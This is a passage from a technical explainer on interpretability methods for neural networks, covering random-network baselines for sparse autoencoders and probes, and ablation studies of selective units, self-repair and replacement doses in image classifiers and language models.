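where v can be any direction at right angles to r. The coefficients follow from the direction having length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a concept's direction is almost at right angles to r anyway, so training can set v very close to it. The latent then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept. By chance, even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

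Several latents together can align with a concept more closely than one can. If ten equally active latents share the same v but have different random parts, the random parts partly cancel when the decoder adds them, and the sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with the concept. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should be active. The soft-frozen SAE therefore tests whether good scores require every latent to point at a concept, not how an SAE that has learned nothing would score.

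Tightening the limit supports this reading. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part can still reach a length of 0.31, and the editing score was 0.681. With the same kind of random directions fully frozen, the editing score fell to 0.562. Most of the ability to edit facts apparently came from the small part that could learn. The probing score changed much less, rising from 0.637 to 0.669.

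Soft-freezing resembles the early part of ordinary training, when an SAE can reconstruct activations well even though most of its directions are still close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues found this in one SAE after 5 percent of training, when it already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end.

### Testing SAEs on known concepts

Nobody knows the correct directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations by adding up random directions that they had chosen. They used 3,200 of these "true features" in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some were active in about 6 percent of examples and others in only 3 out of a million, to imitate the mix of common and rare concepts in text. They counted a feature as recovered if one of the SAE's latents had nearly the same direction.

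The four SAE designs tested all explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 43 percent.

The low percentages and the high explained variance are compatible because most activity comes from common features. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of all activity, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. An SAE can therefore copy activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts, which matters if the concept of interest is rare.

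Even when all the features were equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, so rarity is not the only problem. Those three still explained about 67 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, but its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its random versions again came close to the trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in text.

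A more realistic test needs a language model whose units are known in advance. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model that writes children's stories. Only a few neurons in each of its MLP blocks can be active at a time, which forces the neurons to specialise. They checked how well other methods recovered those neurons. A transcoder, which is trained to predict an MLP block's outputs from its inputs, found directions with 52.6 percent higher cosine similarity to the model's actual neurons than an SAE trained only on the block's outputs.

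### The dead-salmon argument and its menu of nulls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the results from random networks reflect a wider problem. Probes, SAEs, maps of important pixels and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper contends that correcting for multiple comparisons, which would have been enough for the dead salmon fMRI study, is not enough here because many explanations can fit the same measurements equally well. More data cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same results. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated question, a measure of uncertainty and an explicit null hypothesis.

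For a random-network null, the researcher calculates a score for the real network, repeats the analysis on B random networks and counts how many score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

As with random directions, reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks. This requires little compute for a probe but more for an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE, so a baseline of 20 random networks would take ten days at that rate.

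*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, comparing the trained network with 100 random versions of it. Linear probes on the trained network's layers identified the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. The trained network's advantage did tend to grow in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

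Probes can predict sentiment from a random network because they read the average of the activations over all the words in a sentence. Even with random weights, that average depends on which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn from labelled examples that "wonderful" usually appears in positive reviews.

The paper lists several nulls besides fully random weights and notes that they answer different questions. The questions in this table follow from what each null leaves intact.

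| Null | Question it answers | Why a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Would the network's design and its inputs give this score without training? | The inputs may already contain the concept |
| One block with new random weights | Does the score depend on what this block learned? | The residual stream can carry the information past the block |
| Randomly rotated representation | Does the score depend on the layer's own units? | A linear probe or a newly trained SAE can adapt to the rotation |
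| Partly trained checkpoint | Had the result already appeared at this point in training? | The network may have learned the concept early |

A study can need more than one of these baselines. Suppose a neuron in a trained network detects dogs better than any neuron in 100 random networks. Training probably improved the detector, but a random direction in the same trained layer might do just as well, and testing that requires the rotation. A neuron that beats all the rotated directions may still stand out because of the network's design rather than its training, since even an untrained layer with ReLU has preferred axes.

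A partly trained checkpoint can be used to compare when a unit's score rises with when the network learns the task. If the score reaches its final level long before the network can perform the task, the unit alone is not enough for the task. The checkpoint is a poor substitute for an untrained network because it has already learned something.

### What a match with a random network leaves open

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs may have described the random networks correctly. A random network still computes something, and part of what it computes is a scrambled copy of its input. If the input vector is a sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z says how active each concept is, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

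Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active. An SAE could find those concepts again, and a description such as "the word 'serendipitous'" would be accurate in both networks.

Nonlinear layers complicate this and may even add structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU layer. The outputs were easier to rebuild from a few latents than expected for unstructured data, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The researchers leave open whether this effect or the structure of the text matters more in random transformers.

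In either case, a high average explanation score can't establish that a model learned the concepts its latents describe. This flaw in the score doesn't mean the trained model's latents are meaningless. Two SAEs can have the same average even if one contains detectors of single words and the other detectors of sarcasm or legal reasoning, and the entropy results suggest a difference of this kind. A trained model may also use a word detector that it could have had without training.

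*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about parts of speech. The layers that did no better than the random networks still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the word embeddings. The baseline measures how much the trained network adds.

Even that increment can mislead if the random network loses information. In one of the paper's experiments, a linear probe predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The probe explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates from the trained embeddings alone, but about 38 percent after the embeddings had passed through transformer blocks with random weights. A trained block that passed the embeddings on unchanged would therefore score higher than the random blocks without having computed anything about geography. The paper reports that the final layers of the trained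 model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, but this number is large partly because the random networks' scores varied so little. Comparing each layer with the embeddings as well would show whether the model had added spatial information or only preserved it.

Random networks are less useful as a baseline for claims about what a network uses. Heap and colleagues measured how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations, and they note that the result is meaningful only for the trained model. A random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement, so it has no ability that removing a unit could damage.

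## Silencing units in trained networks

Rotations and random networks test what a unit's activation matches, while the network itself runs undisturbed. Testing whether the network depends on the unit takes an ablation, which in its basic form has five steps:

1. Choose a unit, or a group of units, that seems to track a concept.
2. Fix its activation at one value, usually zero, for every input, and leave the rest of the network as it is.
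3. On examples that played no part in the choice, measure the behaviour that should depend on the concept.
4. Measure behaviour that should not depend on it.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of random units from the same layer.

Ablating a unit in a convolutional network means silencing its activation map at every position in the image. Suppose that ablating a unit thought to detect beds lowers an image classifier's accuracy on bedrooms from 60 to 45 percent. If accuracy on beaches falls by as much, the ablation has damaged the network in general. If ablating random units also lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points, the supposed bed unit matters no more for recognizing bedrooms than a random unit does.

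### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues used ablation on a fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They silenced more and more units in ten different random orders and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers also trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. Silencing units reduced accuracy less in the five that did best on new images than in the five that did worst.

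They then silenced units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, silencing selective units did no more damage than silencing unselective ones. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also measures small amounts of information about many classes, gave similar results.

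Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading. They had measured selectivity only for classes, so they cautioned that the result might not hold for units that detect features such as edges or textures.

### Comparing units across layers

The correlation may be weak partly because it pools different layers. In this made-up example, damage is the number of accuracy points lost when the unit is silenced.

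| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

In each layer, silencing the more selective unit harms the network more. Across all four units, however, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm is −0.6. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because the second layer's units are more selective than the first's, but silencing them does less harm.

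Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that later layers of small fully connected networks were generally more selective but also seemed to hold more redundant information, so deletions there did less damage. Selectivity was therefore a poor guide to importance when they ranked all the units of a network together. When they ranked each layer separately, silencing the most selective units first usually did more damage than silencing units at random. This held for networks with ReLU, but the link between selectivity and damage was weak in networks with a different nonlinear function or with batch normalisation.

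Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately, so pooling can't explain everything they found. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. These networks used batch normalisation, which may be why they differ from the ones Amjad and colleagues studied. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. Silencing random units did more damage than silencing the most selective ones in the early and middle parts of the network, but less in the last part.

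The random units in step 5 come from the same layer because of the differences between layers. Otherwise a unit can look important or unimportant merely because of its depth.

### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

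The two measures differ so much because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. Even if deleting a unit cut accuracy on one class from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365, or 0.27 points. The drops of 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms together lowered overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365 ≈ 0.10 points, about half of the bed unit's overall effect.

Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding for overall accuracy, which fell less when they silenced selective units than when they silenced others. In the same network, the finding reversed for the class that suffered most, whose accuracy fell more when they silenced selective units. A unit's selectivity, or the concept it matched, also helped to predict which class that would be. A classifier trained on the units of three networks correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38 to 39 percent of the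 units in two other networks.

The loss in the worst-hit class needs its own baseline because it is the largest of 365 numbers. Suppose that silencing a unit changed the network's answers at random, so that 10 of the 200 test images in each class switched between right and wrong. The worst-hit class would then typically lose 4 or 5 points by chance. Silencing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy in some class by over 10 points, well above that level. Zhou and colleagues also ran a stronger check, using the random rotation from Network Dissection. Silencing a rotated direction lowered accuracy in the worst-hit class less than silencing a unit did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

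They also removed units in groups, repeatedly deleting whichever unit most lowered accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five deletions and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This comparison favours the chosen units, because each was selected for doing the most damage, and some may have ranked first partly by luck.

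The damage also depends on how the network was trained. Dropout silences random units at each training step. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting a single unit there did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and the layer had fewer concept detectors. Deleting a single unit in the preceding layer did more damage than it did without dropout.

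### Accuracy gains after a deletion

In small networks, deleting a single unit can greatly reduce even overall accuracy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6 percent. Deleting one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with losses of more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Deleting another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and mainly affected the digit 1. Four of the 20 units had little effect when deleted.

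Some deletions improved accuracy on a class. One lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had traded some accuracy on 5s for higher accuracy on the other digits. A simpler possibility is that the damaged network labeled more images as 5s. Accuracy on a class counts only the images that belong to it, so a network that labeled every image a 5 would score 100 percent on that digit. A fair measure of concept-specific damage should also count the other images wrongly assigned to the class.

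### The units that a class depends on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used such a measure in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They tested how well a network could tell each of 365 kinds of place from all the others, on a balanced scale where guessing scores 50 percent. The network was VGG-16, a larger image classifier than AlexNet, and they removed units from its last convolutional layer, which has 512. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on held-out images. These are their results for ski resorts.

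| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other places (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut the network's margin over guessing by more than half, and removing the 20 most important units eliminated almost all of it. With only those 20 units left, the network kept 88 percent of the margin, although it could no longer do its full task. The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its score to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

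Silencing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. A single class can account for at most 0.27 points, so more than half of the loss must have come from classes other than ski resort, perhaps other scenes with snow or mountains. An average over many classes can hide damage to the target class and to others, so step 4 should include the classes most closely related to the target.

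The experiment supports a claim about a group of units, because the network's recognition of ski resorts depends on about 20 units that detect parts of the scene. Bau and colleagues did not find a single "ski resort" unit responsible for it. They also found that the units important to the most classes tended to match a named concept best. This is plausible, since a tree detector can help the network recognize many kinds of scene.

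### Switching objects off and on

Bau and colleagues also tested a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images from random numbers. Unlike a tree unit in a classifier, which responds to trees in the input, a tree unit in an image generator becomes active before the image exists. Silencing it can therefore show whether it helps produce trees in the image.

In one experiment, researchers studied a GAN that generates pictures of churches and chose the 20 units in one layer whose activations best matched the trees in its images. They chose the units for this match rather than for how much their removal damaged the output, so the experiment tests the "tree" label directly. Removing the units reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 percent over 10,000 images. Other objects stayed the same, and the network filled the gaps with the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden.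 Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

For the reverse test, they forced 20 door units to high values at a chosen position. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. Forcing the same units in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. The units are therefore sufficient for a door only where one fits the rest of the scene. This still worked much better than forcing the most selective neurons of a language model, which, as described earlier, degraded the text without introducing the concept.

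### Did the network need to learn selective units?

Ablation can't show whether a network that depends on its bed unit could have learned to recognise bedrooms without one, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. The other weights developed during training with the unit in place, so removing it afterwards damages a network that had no chance to adapt. Ablation can also understate a unit's importance when other units hold copies of the same information.

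Networks can adapt to losing units if they are retrained. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the units in one layer of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, then retrained the later layers. After one pass through the training images, accuracy was within one percentage point of its original level. It was still within 4 points after several rounds of deletion and retraining had removed about 80 percent of the layer's units.

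Leavitt and Morcos changed what the network learned in the first place. They added a term for selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

The average covers all hidden units and weights each layer equally. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity in three image classifiers.

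| Network and dataset | Reduction in selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6 to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

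Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried. At the strongest setting for ResNet18, it fell to about 25 percent.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, a stronger penalty made even these combinations less selective, so the networks had not simply shifted selectivity from units to combinations. In the last two, the best combinations remained about as selective as before, so class information there may have moved off single units instead of disappearing.

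The check also covers only linear combinations. Suppose a unit always outputs 2 for cats and switches between 0 and 4 for dogs. Its average is 2 for both classes, so its selectivity is zero, but a later nonlinear layer could still use the unit to tell cats from dogs.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A network that has learned a bed unit may depend on it to recognise bedrooms, even if another network of the same design does equally well without one. Ablation can therefore show that a unit is necessary to a particular trained network, but not that the task requires such a unit.

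### Selectivity early in training

If selective units are mostly dispensable, it is unclear why networks learn them. To find out, Ranadive and colleagues tracked ResNet-50 through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell within a few more passes in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part. Silencing selective units in the early and middle parts generally did more damage at the start of training than at the end, although silencing random units did more damage than silencing selective ones throughout training.

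Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and middle parts of the network, with a strength of α = −20. A network penalised from the beginning learned much less well, but if the penalty began after the first pass or later, the final accuracy was almost normal. They conclude that selective units help the network at the start of training and that those in the finished network are mostly left over from that period.

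This revises the earlier result, since selectivity can be useful for learning a task even if the trained network can do without it. The evidence that reduced selectivity itself caused the harm is weaker, because such a strong penalty might disrupt a newly initialised network whatever property it targeted, and rewarding selectivity in the first few passes did not help. Penalising an unrelated property equally strongly over the same period would test this. When the researchers switched the penalty off after the first few passes, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 further passes.

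### Units that a probe selects and units that a model uses

Researchers often use a probe to choose units in language models, but the probe may not pick the units the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov tested this with the three rankings described earlier, two from probes and one from class averages. They ranked the 768 components of word representations in the multilingual model M-BERT for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, then altered the components.

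Setting components to zero revealed little. The researchers could usually silence about 400 of them in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing how often the model predicted the right word. When errors appeared, they were rarely grammatical errors. The model tended to produce common words such as "and" or, after more deletions, punctuation. In some cases, silencing the lowest-ranked components first worked better than starting with the highest-ranked.

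Antverg and Belinkov therefore tried pushing the components towards the opposite value of the property, for example from masculine to feminine. A successful push should change the gender and keep the word. They pushed the top 50 components for Spanish gender in layer 2, according to the class-average ranking. The model then predicted the right word with the wrong gender in 37 percent of cases and made other errors in another 12 percent. Setting the same 50 components to zero produced errors in only 1 percent of cases, and none of these errors changed the gender alone.

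The probe that assumes bell-shaped activations was the best at finding small sets of components from which a classifier could predict a property. But for grammatical number in Spanish in layer 12, pushing its top 140 components produced the intended error in only 16 percent of predictions, while pushing the top 80 from the class-average ranking produced it in 40 percent.

However, that comparison favours the class-average ranking. The push moves each component in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and the ranking's top components have the largest differences, so they receive the largest pushes. Some of the ranking's advantage may therefore come from the size of the pushes rather than better information about what the model uses. Equalising the total size of the pushes would show how much. The top component also moved by eight times the difference between its class averages,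 which may take it far outside its normal range.

The distinction between readable and used information has held up in newer work. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats the comparison with SAE latents instead of components. It ranks the latents by their weight in a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them, then intervenes on the top latents from each ranking and on random controls. The two top groups overlapped only weakly. Intervening on the smaller set shared by both groups consistently changed the probe's prediction and the model's behaviour, so those latents are better candidates than ones chosen by the probe alone.

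### Neuron ablation in recent language models

Recent studies use the same basic procedure, often with stricter controls. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in a separately trained model. Silencing all 2,672 of them in Pythia-160M, about 7 percent of its MLP neurons, made the model much worse at predicting text. Each of the five comparison sets contained other neurons, matching the number of Rosetta neurons in each layer, so differences between layers can't explain the result. But the test measured prediction in general, so it doesn't show what any of these neurons encode.

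*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) comes closer to the bed-unit experiment. It looks for neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as "match" in sport and "match" for lighting a fire. The test measures perplexity, which rises as a model becomes worse at predicting a text. In GPT-2, silencing the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Silencing equally many neurons that did not distinguish the senses changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. The effects were tiny, as they were for the bed unit, but predictions got worse only for the sense whose neurons were silenced. In models with up to 345 million parameters, silencing sense-selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as silencing the controls, but in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed the output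 only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

Some studies also choose the neurons using one task and measure the damage on another. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) silences the neurons that matter for one task, then compares the losses on other tasks in the same domain with the losses in different domains. It leaves out the task used to find the neurons, where damage is almost certain. This tests whether the neurons serve a general ability or just one set of questions.

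The effect of silencing also depends on the type of component. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), silencing selected components of the hidden states lowered accuracy, but silencing random ones lowered it almost as much. Silencing random attention and MLP neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, so a targeted effect would be easier to detect there. This difference would be expected if single components of the hidden states have no special meaning, but silencing random ones may also have done so much damage that it hid any effect specific to the selected ones.

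The effect of silencing a single neuron in a large model can be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, silenced MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured the change in how well it predicted its own written reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone can cause. When Mishra ranked neurons separately on two halves of the data, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.059. It was 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

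Mishra also silenced 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of silencing each group with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Silencing a whole group usually made the predictions worse, but the individual effects added up to an improvement in every group. Mishra takes this as evidence that the neurons' effects cancel out. Measurement error is another possible explanation. If every single-neuron measurement contains the same small error, each sum contains 100 times that error, which could give all 50 sums the same sign.

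Mishra's measure is an average over all the reasoning text, so silencing a neuron that matters only for sentences about state capitals would barely change it, just as it would barely change overall accuracy. Arora and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows that such neurons exist, since rescaling one neuron changed most of a larger model's answers about capitals.

The choice of text to score can matter just as much. Mishra ranked attention heads, which are larger components than neurons, by how much removing them hurt the model's prediction of its final answer. This gave almost no signal, because the model had usually stated the answer in its reasoning and only had to copy it. Mishra then removed the 40 to 44 lowest-ranked heads from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Their accuracy on school mathematics problems was 28 and 32 points lower than when Mishra ranked the heads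 using the reasoning text.

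## How ablation can give the wrong answer

Ablation can miss units that the network uses and pick out units that have no special connection with the concept. The first error can occur with just two units that do the same job. Suppose units 1 and 2 of the sport network both output 4 for sport and 1 for other topics. The next layer takes the larger of the two activations and flags the text if that value exceeds 2.5.

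| Units set to zero | Larger activation, sport | Larger activation, other topics | Sport texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | All |
| Unit 1 | 4 | 1 | All |
| Unit 2 | 4 | 1 | All |
| Both | 0 | 0 | None |

Removing either unit alone doesn't change the behaviour, but removing both destroys it. As in the earlier version with a threshold of 3, each unit is sufficient but not necessary, so it would be wrong to conclude from the single ablations that the network doesn't use them.

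Removing units in pairs would reveal their role, but a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs and more than 11 billion groups of three, so researchers need some idea of where to look. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues started from a known set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Earlier research had found three heads in GPT-2 small that supply the right name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It had also found eight backup heads that matter more when the main ones are removed.

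Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60 percent of the time, not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance. When they instead ranked the heads by how much this effect grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure rose to 94 percent.

### How later layers make up for a loss

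The two units in the sport example are always active. In language models, later components can also change what they do after an ablation, which produces self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays.

The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways, both using the logit of the model's top prediction. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to this logit. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers recompute theirs.

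For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One might expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 add more to the logit. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top prediction's logit, also lowered it less.

In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so an ablation there would show only about 30 percent of the layer's own contribution. The compensation was also fairly regular in some layers. At layer 23 of 32, for example, the size of the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

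McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for why models learn backups, though some researchers had suspected it was.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and smaller ablations might have cleaner effects. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

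self-repair = change in the logit of the correct word − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, in models from several families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model's prediction improved after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, but they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

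The first is the normalisation of the residual stream just before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream and so reduces the divisor, which amplifies everything that remains. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, then for a head in the last layer

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to make r equal to 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

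Second, later neurons can partly cancel an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head often restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of the words examined.

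The measured drop of 0.3 correctly estimates how much the output depends on the head when the rest of the network can respond, but it is a poor estimate of how strongly the head itself promotes the word. Researchers who report that a component "matters little" should therefore state which of these quantities they measured.

### Neurons that help judge statements true or false

These studies removed whole layers or heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied self-repair after interventions on single neurons. They asked four chat models whether short factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. For each model, they kept the pairs it judged correctly and measured its margin, the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones.

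They identified one or two "core" neurons per model whose activations clearly separated true from false statements. To test these neurons, they replaced each one's activation with its value on the partner statement. The table adds the margins for true and false statements.

| Model | Core neurons | Margin, intact | Margin, core swapped | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7 |
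| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6 |

These are very large effects for so few neurons, but a swap does more than remove the signal for the correct answer, because it also puts in the signal for the wrong one. If the margin changes in proportion to the signal, removing the signal without reversing it would reduce the margin by only about half as much, or 26 to 28 percent. Other parts of the models must also carry a good deal of information about the answer, because in the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked true and false statements separately, the average margin still favoured the correct answer after the swap.

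### The replacement value as a dose

Setting a neuron to zero need not remove its signal either. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value v as a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the tested statement and on its partner, and Δ is the activation on the partner minus the activation on the tested statement. A dose of 1 keeps the neuron at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner.

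Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, m = 2 and Δ = 1 − 3 = −2. Setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 2(2 − 2)/(−2) = 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which is past full reversal, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement.

On the false partner, m is still 2 but Δ is +2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +2. The ablation pushes both answers towards "false", so on the false statement it strengthens the signal for the correct answer. Someone who tested only true statements would conclude that the neuron is very important for accuracy, and someone who tested only false ones might conclude that it is harmful.

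The table shows the doses that common replacement methods would give this neuron, assuming its average over the whole dataset is 2.4.

| Replacement | New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the dataset | 2.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Value from a typical true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
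| Value from a typical false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Averages are usually a better choice than zero here, because the average over equally many true and false statements tends to lie near the midpoint. But an average can still be a very bad choice for an individual pair, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations, so a small difference produces a large dose. If a neuron's activations on a pair are 2.9 and 2.7, then m = 2.8 and Δ = −0.2, and replacing its activation with 2.4 gives a dose of −4. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, replacement with the average sometimes gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

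If an ablation replaces a neuron's value with its value on another input, and that input is equally likely to be true or false, the signal either stays roughly the same or reverses. The signal averages near zero across tests, but almost no single test removes it. Averaging the results over many replacement values gives a more stable estimate, but that estimate still mixes the effects of unchanged and reversed signals.

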